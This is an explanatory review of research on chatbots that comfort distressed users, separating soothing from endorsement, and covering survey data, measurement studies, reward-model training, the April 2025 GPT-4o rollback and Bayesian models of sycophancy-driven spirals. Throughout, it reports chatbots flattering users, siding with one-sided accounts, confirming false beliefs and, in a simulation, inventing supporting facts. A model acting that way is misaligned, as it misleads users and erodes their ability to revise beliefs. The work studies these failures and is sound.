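# Emotionally validating chatbots: effects on users' reflective autonomy and on how they form beliefs

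## What is emotional validation by a chatbot, and what is it feared to do?

Emotional validation means communicating that a person's feelings are understandable, without necessarily agreeing with their account of events. Psychotherapists use it deliberately, and friends often do it without knowing the term. Chatbots now do it for millions of people who write to them about quarrels, loneliness and worry. They often go further and agree with the user's version of what happened. Critics fear that people who regularly get such replies become surer of their first interpretation and worse at questioning it. The effects on users depend heavily on whether the chatbot is comforting them or agreeing with them, and the two are easy to confuse.

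Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend has cancelled their plans again and obviously despises her. The chatbot could just comfort her: "I'm sorry. You were looking forward to tonight, and a last-minute cancellation hurts." It could comfort her and take her side: "I'm sorry, that hurts. Someone who keeps doing this doesn't respect you, and you deserve better friends." Or it could comfort her and suggest other explanations: "I'm sorry, that hurts. Did she say why? People also cancel when they're exhausted or short of money."

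All of these replies include emotional validation. The remark about deserving better friends adds **endorsement**, which is agreement with a person's explanation of what happened or with their moral judgment of themselves or others. Asking whether the friend gave a reason is **reframing**, which means offering or inviting a different interpretation of the situation. Reframing doesn't have to imply that the user is wrong, since the friend may have no good reason.

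**Emotional mirroring** means matching the kind and intensity of emotion that the user expresses. A chatbot mirrors a furious user by sounding furious too, but it can validate the fury without mirroring it by calmly saying that it makes sense. Mirroring is also separate from endorsement in principle, though it is hard to sound furious on someone's behalf without implying that somebody wronged them.

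**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users beyond what the evidence warrants. Endorsement is not sycophantic when the evidence supports it. If the friend had texted "I can't stand you", for example, it would be accurate to agree that she dislikes the user. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompanionBench*, a test of how well chatbots provide companionship, that a fluent, empathetic reply can still be sycophantic if a measured challenge would have served the user better. They therefore score emotional validation and "calibrated challenge" separately, because a single score for warmth would reward flattery.

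Comfort and endorsement are harder to separate than these definitions suggest, because feelings often involve beliefs. The user is hurt partly because she thinks her friend despises her. "Your hurt is understandable" can mean that anyone who believed this would be hurt, or that the facts justify the hurt. She may well hear the second meaning when the chatbot's words support only the first. "It's painful when a friend treats you with contempt" sounds like pure comfort but presupposes that the friend did treat her with contempt.

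### Validation in psychotherapy

Therapists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In a 1957 paper on the conditions for personality change, the American psychologist Carl Rogers listed "unconditional positive regard" among the things a client needs from a therapist. He meant warmly accepting everything the client experiences, without requiring the client to feel or think the right things. The therapist accepts the person and the experience, so if a client says that his brother hates him, the therapist can fully accept that he feels hated and hold no opinion about the brother. Rogers also asked for empathy, which meant sensing the client's world as if it were one's own without ever losing the "as if", and for genuineness, which rules out pretending to agree.

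Rogers expected acceptance to make people's beliefs less rigid. On his theory, people shut out experiences that threaten their picture of themselves, and someone who no longer has to defend that picture can examine it. Critics fear nearly the opposite from chatbots, so we cannot assume that validation is harmful.

Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who created dialectical behaviour therapy for chronically suicidal patients, broke validation into steps that therapists could learn. She describes six in *Levels of Validation*. The examples below apply these steps to the cancelled evening.

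| What the therapist does | What it might sound like |
|---|---|
| 1. Pays attention | (Hears the whole story before replying) |
| 2. Reflects back without judgment | "She cancelled, and you took it to mean that she despises you." |
| 3. Works out what is probably going on with the person and says it | "I wonder if you also feel foolish for having looked forward to it." |
| 4. Shows an understanding of the causes | "A close friend dropped you at school, so a cancellation frightens you." |
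| 5. Acknowledges what is valid | "You lost an evening you had planned for. That is disappointing." |
| 6. Treats the person as an equal | "Most people have at some point felt sure that a friend had gone off them." |

The difference between steps four and five can let a therapist comfort a client without endorsing her beliefs. Linehan calls the fourth step easy, because all things have causes. False beliefs have causes too, so a therapist can always say honestly how the client came to hold one. The fifth step, acknowledging what is valid, requires a judgment about what is valid. The disappointment is valid, but a cancelled evening is not enough evidence for the claim that the friend despises her.

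Linehan makes the restriction explicit in Macmillan's *Marsha Linehan Conducts Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, a recorded session with her own commentary: "you validate the valid, you don't validate the invalid." Her client has hit a woman he was in a relationship with and does not see why this is an issue, since she hit him too. When he says he cannot know what Linehan is thinking, she agrees, because it is true. She then tells him matter-of-factly that almost no relationship can survive hitting and that he would have to work on stopping.

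A later exchange in the session is harder to classify. The client protests that it is unfair to ask him to change when others betrayed him, and Linehan answers "Right, exactly." On its own, that reply is endorsement. A few lines later, she says there is probably some truth in both his need to change and his complaint of unfairness, and she asks him to work out both. Someone grading her replies one at a time would mark her down for agreeing with him and would miss how she used that agreement.

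Linehan also heard only one side, as a chatbot does. When the client asks why they are discussing his conduct and not the woman's, Linehan replies that she does not have the woman in therapy. She treats the woman's absence as a reason to work on what he can change. A chatbot that calls the absent friend disrespectful is judging someone it knows only through the user's complaint.

### Who turns to chatbots for support

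*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots. One in ten of all adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, which is 20% and 8% of chatbot users. In the same survey, 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). Another Pew study found that 12% of US teenagers did so (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

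*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of internet-using US adults in May turned to AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes". This is much higher than Pew's one in ten, largely because the category was broader. Newsday reported that it included entertainment and romantic chats as well as relationship advice and connection when alone. Pew's figure is the better guide to emotional support in the ordinary sense, but the Elon survey does show how far such conversations extend into decisions. According to the university's summary, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 39% of these users had turned to AI about career or education and 31% about family issues.

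A **companion chatbot**, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, which people mostly use to look things up or get work done. Public worry has centred on companion apps, but the assistants have far more users. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI.

Many of those users did not come looking for comfort. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that support usually begins by accident, as when someone who wants help with a tense email starts venting about the colleague it is addressed to. They cite company reports that roughly 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, which is still a very large number of interactions. Researchers can therefore learn little from studies of people who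 chose a companion app about someone who asked for help with an email and also got an opinion of her colleague.

In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 39% of Americans said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said the reverse. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users about their own happiness, 74% said that chatbots neither help nor hurt it. Neither result is strong evidence of how chatbots affect users, because the public is guessing about other people, and users who have stopped considering alternative explanations would have difficulty noticing that they have.

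### Two claims

The fear combines two separate claims. The first is that validation makes people more certain than they should be, or narrows the range of explanations they consider. The second is that it weakens **reflective autonomy**, the ability to examine one's beliefs, desires and values, and to keep or revise them for reasons one recognizes as one's own.

People who use chatbots for support have themselves raised the worry that validation can reinforce false beliefs. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found a recurring tension that they call "validation versus delusion". In the extreme case, a **delusional spiral**, a user grows more confident in a false belief over a long exchange as the chatbot keeps confirming it. The same discussions also credit chatbots with prompting people to reflect, which is a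 reason to doubt that their influence is only harmful.

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, lists "risks to human autonomy" among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, but on any account it is different from having accurate beliefs. The user in the example might become far too sure that her friend despises her, yet drop the idea the next morning when she learns that the friend's father is in hospital. Her belief was wrong for a night, but her ability to revise it was intact. Someone else might hold sensible views about all her friends and yet have lost the habit of working anything out before asking a chatbot what to think. Evidence that chatbots distort users' beliefs is therefore not automatically evidence that they weaken users' autonomy,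 and vice versa.

### Certainty, extremity and narrowing

In the claim about belief, "more convinced" can mean several things. **Certainty** is how confident a person says they are that a belief or judgment is right. **Attitude extremity** is how far their stated position is from the midpoint of the scale. **Narrowing** is a decrease in the range of explanations or viewpoints they take seriously.

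Suppose a researcher asks the user, before and after the chat, to rate her friend's attitude to her from −3 (despises me) to +3 (adores me), to say how sure she is of that rating, and to list the explanations for the cancellation that she would take seriously. If she answers −2 both times but goes from 50% to 90% sure, only her certainty has risen. If she moves from −1 to −3 and stays 60% sure, only the extremity of her rating has changed. Her rating and certainty might also stay the same while her list shrinks from five explanations to two. A study that recorded only ratings and certainty would then report that the chat had no effect, although she has stopped considering most of the ways she could be wrong. A measure of extremity would also miss a move from −2 to +2, a complete change of mind, because both ratings are equally far from zero.

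None of these changes is harmful in itself. If the friend sends a photo of a positive flu test, the user should become more certain of one explanation and rule out most of the others. An increase in her certainty is warranted when it comes from evidence and is about as large as that evidence supports.

Suppose she starts out 20% sure that her friend despises her, which is odds of 1 to 4. An acquaintance then passes on a snide remark from the friend. If such a remark is four times as likely from someone who despises her as from someone who does not, the odds become even and she should be 50% sure. Suppose instead that she consults a chatbot that has only her account to go on and would have agreed with her whatever the friend felt. Its agreement is equally likely either way, so it should leave her at 20%. If the agreement makes her 50% sure, the increase is unwarranted, even if the friend does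 despise her.

A chatbot can raise a user's certainty legitimately, though. It might ask a question that reminds the user of three earlier cancellations, or explain a pattern of controlling behaviour to someone whose partner has talked her out of trusting her own judgment. Greater certainty may relieve and protect her, and a chatbot that kept suggesting kinder readings of her partner's behaviour would harm her.

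This makes real disputes hard to study, since the researcher rarely knows what the friend or partner did. One remedy is to use questions with known answers. Another is to randomly assign people to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that does not. The assignment is unrelated to who was right in the quarrel, so if the replies add no new facts or arguments, better evidence cannot explain a difference in certainty between the groups.

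## How often do chatbots endorse a user's interpretation while comforting them, and why?

Chatbots comfort distressed users in almost every reply and endorse their interpretation in a sizeable minority of replies. The most detailed evidence on both comes from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. In August and September 2026, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times: once with no special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as the writer's licensed therapist.

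Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies for nine behaviours. They marked whether each behaviour was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The examples here illustrate the nine behaviours using the case of the friend who cancelled.

| Group | Behaviour | What it might sound like |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "It makes sense that you're hurt." |
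| Soothe | Calming | "You don't have to decide anything tonight." |
| Soothe | Esteem support | "You're a loyal friend." |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation | "She may have been exhausted." |
| Reframe | Psychological explanation | "People who feel rejected often read silence as hostility." |
| Reframe | Disputing the user's moral judgment | "Cancelling a dinner isn't a betrayal." |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the user's explanation | "She obviously has no respect for you." |
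| Endorse | Agreeing with the user's moral judgment | "That was selfish of her." |
| Endorse | Raising the emotional intensity | "I'm livid on your behalf." |

The three groups came from a factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to rise and fall together. Across the 8,930 replies that both judges scored, the correlation between Soothe and Endorse was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so more comforting replies were barely more likely to take the user's side. Soothe was somewhat correlated with Reframe (0.31), while Endorse was nearly unrelated to Reframe (−0.10).

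This is good evidence that a chatbot can comfort people without agreeing with them. The exact figure is less reliable, because nearly all the replies were soothing, which left little variation to correlate, and because the judges were instructed to score each behaviour independently.

Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, each reframing behaviour in 68% to 85%, and each endorsing behaviour in 19% to 40%. The endorsement figures may be slightly too high because the judges may have counted replies that only repeated the user's explanation as the user's own view. Such replies match the weakest level of agreement on the judges' scale, but a sample answer in their instructions marks one as a "yes".

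Other models comfort people just as routinely. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 validated emotions in 89% to 96% of their replies to 1,000 Reddit posts. Most replies followed the same template of paraphrasing the user, validating the feeling, and then giving advice or information. In a smaller test, the older GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 asked the user a question in only 1% to 11% of replies. If a chatbot doesn't ask whether the friend gave a reason, it has to guess or accept the user's version.

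### Friends endorse more than therapists

In Chi and colleagues' experiment, persona instructions of just a couple of sentences changed what kind of support the model gave. The table shows the change from the replies without a persona, in standard deviations (a measure of how much replies typically vary).

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
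| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas made the model more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and the therapist less, though these shifts were modest. The friend agreed with the user's explanation more often than the therapist did, by 13 percentage points, and with the user's moral judgment more often by 7 points. The two did not reliably differ in how often they raised the emotional intensity, so the extra endorsement mostly came in calm replies. Every post received all three replies, so differences between users' stories cannot explain the pattern. An earlier run with GPT-5.3 showed shifts in the same direction.

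The model also endorsed people's interpretations more when they vented than when they asked for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjustment for the posts' length, topic, negativity and level of conflict. Chi and colleagues had separately compared posts by 14,040 people who used both venting and advice forums, and found that they wrote in more all-or-nothing terms when venting and more tentatively when asking for advice. The model therefore tended to agree more in the setting where people state their interpretations more absolutely.

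Companion apps usually present the chatbot as a friend or partner, so one would expect them to endorse users' interpretations more often than assistants do. Chi and colleagues did not test companion apps and looked only at first replies.

### Readers often miss it

To find out whether lay readers notice endorsement, Chi and colleagues showed 94 American adults a post with its three replies and asked them to look for the nine behaviours. Two trained raters from a university counselling programme independently scored 60 of the 90 replies. They agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of lay readers identified 18 of these (60%). Lay readers seldom saw endorsement where both trained raters saw none.

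Lay raters missed two in five of the 30 instances of endorsement, even though these were clear enough for both trained raters to mark. With so few instances, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 42% and 75%. Lay raters did only a little better at spotting reframing (67%). The trained raters also had trouble with endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40 for endorsement and 0.80 for soothing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

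The same adults rated how helpful each reply was from 0 to 4. The friend persona averaged 2.87, the therapist persona 2.78 and the model without a persona 2.73, differences too small to distinguish from chance. A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings would not learn that one persona endorsed users' interpretations more than another.

### Models compared with people

People endorse each other's interpretations too, so we need a human comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Between March and August 2025 they tested 11 models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They measured how often a reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, but did not measure comfort.

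Their first dataset held 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer, usually a top-rated Reddit comment. The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The human rate was 39%, so a reader would naturally work out a rate of about 58% for the models. That is wrong, because the 49% is a gap in percentage points. The published chart labels each model with its difference from the human 39%, and the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, lists the rates themselves. They run from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek-V3, with an average of 87%. That is 48 points above the human rate, and more than double it. (The published paper gives both 48% and 49%.)

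These rates leave out most replies, however. Human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality, so Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly affirmed or explicitly rejected the user's action. This removed 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. The preprint's counts allow a calculation over all replies:

| Share of all replies to advice requests | Average model | People |
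|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirm the action | about 25% | 12% |
| Explicitly reject the action | about 3% | 19% |

Models approved about twice as often as people and disapproved about a sixth as often. The 87% figure therefore comes more from how rarely models disapproved than from how often they approved. The human responses may also be unusually blunt, since Reddit users upvote blunt comments.

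The second dataset consisted of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had blamed, so the human rate of clearing the writer was 0%. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. Some of these disagreements with the forum may be honest differences of opinion or random errors, so 51% is an upper limit on how often the models sided with users to please them. The result still held when the researchers used other human judges as the baseline.

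The third dataset contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Models affirmed the action in 47% of the replies that took an explicit stance, with rates from 22% for Qwen2.5 to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's rate was 57%, but it took an explicit stance in only 8% of its replies. These statements had no human comparison.

The difference between the 87% and Chi and colleagues' 19% to 40% doesn't show that models have improved, because the two studies count different things over different sets of replies. They even classify some replies in opposite ways. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that she did nothing wrong, Chi and colleagues classify the reply as Reframe because it disputes her judgment. Cheng and colleagues treat such replies as sycophantic because they tell her what she hopes to hear. Either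 classification could be right, depending on what she did. Neither team knew the facts of users' disputes, so neither measured directly how much of the agreement was unwarranted.

### Mirroring in companion chats

Chatbots can mirror a user's emotions as well as her opinions. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, measured this in more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. Users had posted screenshots of the conversations to Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A vision model transcribed the screenshots, and an emotion classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions. The researchers then paired each user message with the chatbot's immediate reply.

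For each emotion, Chu and colleagues estimated how much the score of the chatbot's reply rose when the user's score rose. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose equally, and a slope of 0 that they were unrelated. The slope was 0.33 for joy, 0.31 for love, 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. The chatbots mirrored joy about three times as strongly as anger, and overall they expressed less anger than the users did. With slopes so far below 1, the chatbots are more accurately described as partly matching users' emotions than as amplifying them. Chu and colleagues call this amplification because replies to an angry outburst were angrier than the chatbots' average.

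The reported average similarity between the emotional profiles of messages and replies was 0.46, significantly above zero. This is a weak test, because scores that are never negative almost always produce a similarity above zero. In a better test, which compared real conversations with randomly paired speakers, the emotions of real partners followed each other more closely.

People tend to post their strangest conversations, and the models behind these apps are now several generations old. The measurements also do not show whether a chatbot that sounded angry agreed with the user about who was at fault. In Chi and colleagues' much newer replies, GPT-5.6 raised the emotional intensity only 19% of the time, less often than it used either of the other two forms of endorsement, so a check for heated language would miss most of its endorsement.

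### What the chatbot knows about the user

The studies of single messages tested models that had no information about the user beyond one post, but many chatbots now remember earlier conversations. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave invented user profiles, with details such as age, job and personality, to nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered the same question with and without a profile, and GPT-4o mini judged which answer showed more of a given behaviour. A result of 50% would mean the profile made no difference.

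In tests on two sets of 250 prompts, personalized answers gave users more comfort without endorsing their interpretations more. On requests for advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating than the unpersonalized one 66% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time. On r/AmITheAsshole disputes, it was more validating 64% of the time, while acceptance of the user's framing stayed level (51%), as did the assignment of blame.

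The result for advice may partly reflect the set-up. Kelley and Riedl had cut each request down to its central question, so a model without a profile had little material for challenging the user. In debates, however, where the user only said whether she agreed or disagreed with the model, the personalized reply was more open to her position in 70% of comparisons. In ten-round arguments, which they ran only with Qwen3 235B, the model abandoned its position more often when rebuttals drew on the user's supposed personal experience, but not when it was only given a profile.

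Real histories seem to matter more than invented profiles. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 users. Giving a model a memory profile of the user increased overly affirmative replies the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more sycophantic even when the added context was synthetic and unrelated to the user. Models reflected users' viewpoints more only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately. The study is small, but it is closer to how people use chatbots than single-message tests are, and it suggests that those tests underestimate how much agreement a regular user receives.

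### How training rewards agreement

Chatbots learn much of this behaviour from people's preferences. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and shows raters pairs of its replies to the same message. The raters pick the reply they like better. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives every reply a score *r*, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

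P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If response A takes the user's side, response B is equally comforting but neutral, and raters choose A 60% of the time, then A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the last step, fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the original odds of giving reply A rather than reply B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With even odds at the start and β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot then sides with the user 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred that it didn't. With a much stronger penalty (β = 1), it would do so 60% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real reward models score many qualities at once, but the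 example shows how fine-tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into near-constant behavior.

There is direct evidence for the first step. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, analysed the preference data that developers use for such training. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. However, preferences cannot fully explain sycophancy, because the researchers found some in a model before this training began.

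It is less clear whether raters prefer endorsement in emotional conversations. Chi and colleagues' lay raters found the friend and the therapist equally helpful, and such ratings would give a developer no reason to train a chatbot to endorse more or less. By contrast, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies higher in quality. The results may differ partly because Chi and colleagues' raters were reading about a stranger's troubles, while Cheng and colleagues' participants were discussing their own conflicts or imagining themselves in one. The second situation is closer to that of a user who clicks "thumbs up".

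### Training for warmth

Developers may also encourage agreement unintentionally by making a chatbot friendlier. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic...* (2025). They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on warmer replies. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained to sound cold did not deteriorate in this way, so the warmth was probably responsible, not the extra training. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

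By contrast, Chi and colleagues' chatbot was more soothing and endorsed less when told to act as a therapist. The results probably differ because one method trains a model to be warm in general, while the other asks it to play a specific role. Warm people often agree with each other in ordinary human writing, so a model that learns a generally warm style may also learn to agree. Therapists are expected to be kind but also to ask questions. A chatbot can therefore comfort users without endorsing their interpretations, but a developer who trains for general warmth may well get both.

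### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised everything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company later wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and concluded that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had changed other things at the same time, including how the model used memory, and suspected that the changes had caused the problem together, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in trials seemed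 to like the new version, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

Withdrawing the update removed an extreme case, but the ordinary tendency to approve of what users do remained. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update. When it took an explicit stance on what an advice seeker had done or planned, it approved 91% of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, approved at the same rate.

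## How could agreement make even a careful reasoner more certain of something false?

A user who doesn't realize that a chatbot would have agreed with her anyway may count each agreement as evidence and become more certain of what she already suspected, even if her reasoning is flawless. Two papers from February 2026 model this mathematically, with users who make no logical errors and don't want flattery. The users' only mistake is about how the chatbot chooses its replies, and most of the danger disappears once they correct it.

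### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how far a piece of evidence should move her. In odds form it is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The snide remark in the earlier example had a ratio of 4, and the automatic agreement had a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so weak evidence builds up quickly. Five independent replies with a ratio of 1.5 each multiply the odds by about 7.6.

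The user has to work out the ratio from what she believes about the source, because the rule does not supply it. If an acquaintance passes on everything the friend says, a snide remark means a lot. If he passes on only the nasty remarks, it means much less, because even affectionate people say something nasty now and then.

### Examples made to fit

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a chatbot that supplies examples. A user who has seen data d₀ has a degree of belief p(h | d₀) in each of several hypotheses h. She picks one of them, h*, with probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An honest chatbot would ignore h* and draw its next example, d₁, from the world. With more examples, her beliefs would converge on the hypothesis that predicts the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from the examples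 one would expect if h* were true. She treats d₁ as if it came from the world and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

To find her average belief in h afterwards, Batista and Griffiths add up her new belief for each possible example, weighted by how often the chatbot gives that example:

average belief in h = Σ over d₁ of [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / S(d₁)] × S(d₁), where S(d₁) = Σ over h* of p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀)

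The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. Its denominator, S(d₁), is how often the user expects to see d₁. It is also how often the chatbot produces d₁, because the chatbot draws its examples from the user's own beliefs. The two S(d₁) terms cancel, leaving p(h | d₀) times the sum of p(d₁ | h) over all examples. That sum is 1, so the average belief stays at p(h | d₀).

An example with invented numbers shows how this average can stay the same while individual users' beliefs change. Suppose many users are each 20% sure that a friend despises them. The chatbot offers each user either a cold sign or a warm one. A cold sign has a probability of 80% if the friend despises her and 20% if not. One in five users voices the suspicion, and these users get a cold sign 80% of the time. The rest say that the friend is probably fine, and they get a cold sign 20% of the time. Overall, 32% of users see a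 cold sign and become 50% sure that the friend despises them, while 68% see a warm sign and drop to about 6%. The average is still 20%, but it is now 41% among users who voiced the suspicion and 15% among those who voiced the kinder view.

If the conversations continue in this way, nearly every user ends up certain. One in five becomes sure that her friend despises her, and four in five become sure of the opposite. These proportions would be the same even if every friend adored the user.

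The average stays the same only because users voice each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. People who write to a chatbot about a quarrel are more likely to voice their fear than that proportion implies. If all the users in the example had voiced the suspicion, their average confidence would have risen to 41% after a single reply and kept rising. The unchanged average is therefore a rather optimistic estimate for emotional conversations.

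### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them. Most guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried sequences that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12. The real rule was "increasing numbers", so all of those sequences fit it too. Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, as *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts.

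Looking for examples that fit one's guess can be rational. It fails here because the guess is narrower than the truth, so every example that fits the guess also fits the truth. The same can happen with ordinary suspicions. If the friend is overworked and cancels on everybody, each new cancellation will fit the user's theory that the friend despises her. She needs to hear about the other people the friend has cancelled on.

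In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to talk to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for three rounds. In each round, participants saw a sequence, gave their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely that guess was to be right. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the AI supplied the next two sequences. The researchers randomly varied the AI's instructions.

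| Condition | How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule Disconfirming | To break the participant's stated rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | As it liked, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% | (only charted) |
| Rule Confirming | To fit the participant's stated rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
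| Default GPT | As it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with the default chatbot, and chance cannot plausibly explain that gap. The evidence for the other differences in how often groups found the rule is much weaker. The confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), although comparing them was the most direct test of the theory. The default group did significantly worse than the disconfirming group only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

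Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to one instructed to confirm. The two groups did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.69) or confidence (p = 0.16). But the equivalence test for discovery allowed a gap of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's success rate, so it could not have ruled out a sizeable difference.

The confidence results are stronger. Participants with the confirming bot ended up much surer than those with the disconfirming one. This was also true of people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale with the confirming bot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. However, most of the gap between the default and random groups comes from the fall in the random group, since the default chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points. The default chatbot's main effect was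 that people who were wrong did not find out. Participants also rated whichever rule they held at the time, so some of the fall in the random group reflects doubts about a new guess rather than less confidence in the old one.

Dropouts slightly complicate the comparison. In the random group, 16.1% of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because contradiction is frustrating. Even if everyone who left the random group had failed to find the rule, its success rate would fall only to about a quarter, still four times the default rate.

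The Agreeable condition is the most relevant to the difference between comfort and endorsement. Its chatbot was instructed to make participants feel intelligent and correct, yet they found the rule twice as often as participants who used the default chatbot. With roughly a hundred people per group, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the praise did extra harm. The harm seems to come from which examples the chatbot picks, and it can pick misleading ones in a neutral tone. None of the five chatbots offered comfort, though, because the number task didn't upset anyone.

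### A simulated spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations. Their user wants to know which of two claims is true. Suppose the false one is that her friend despises her and the true one is that the friend does not. She starts at even odds, and each round has four steps:

1. She voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her belief in it.
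2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot replies. With probability π, its rate of sycophancy, it reports whatever will most strengthen the view she has just voiced, and it may invent this. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. She updates her belief.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

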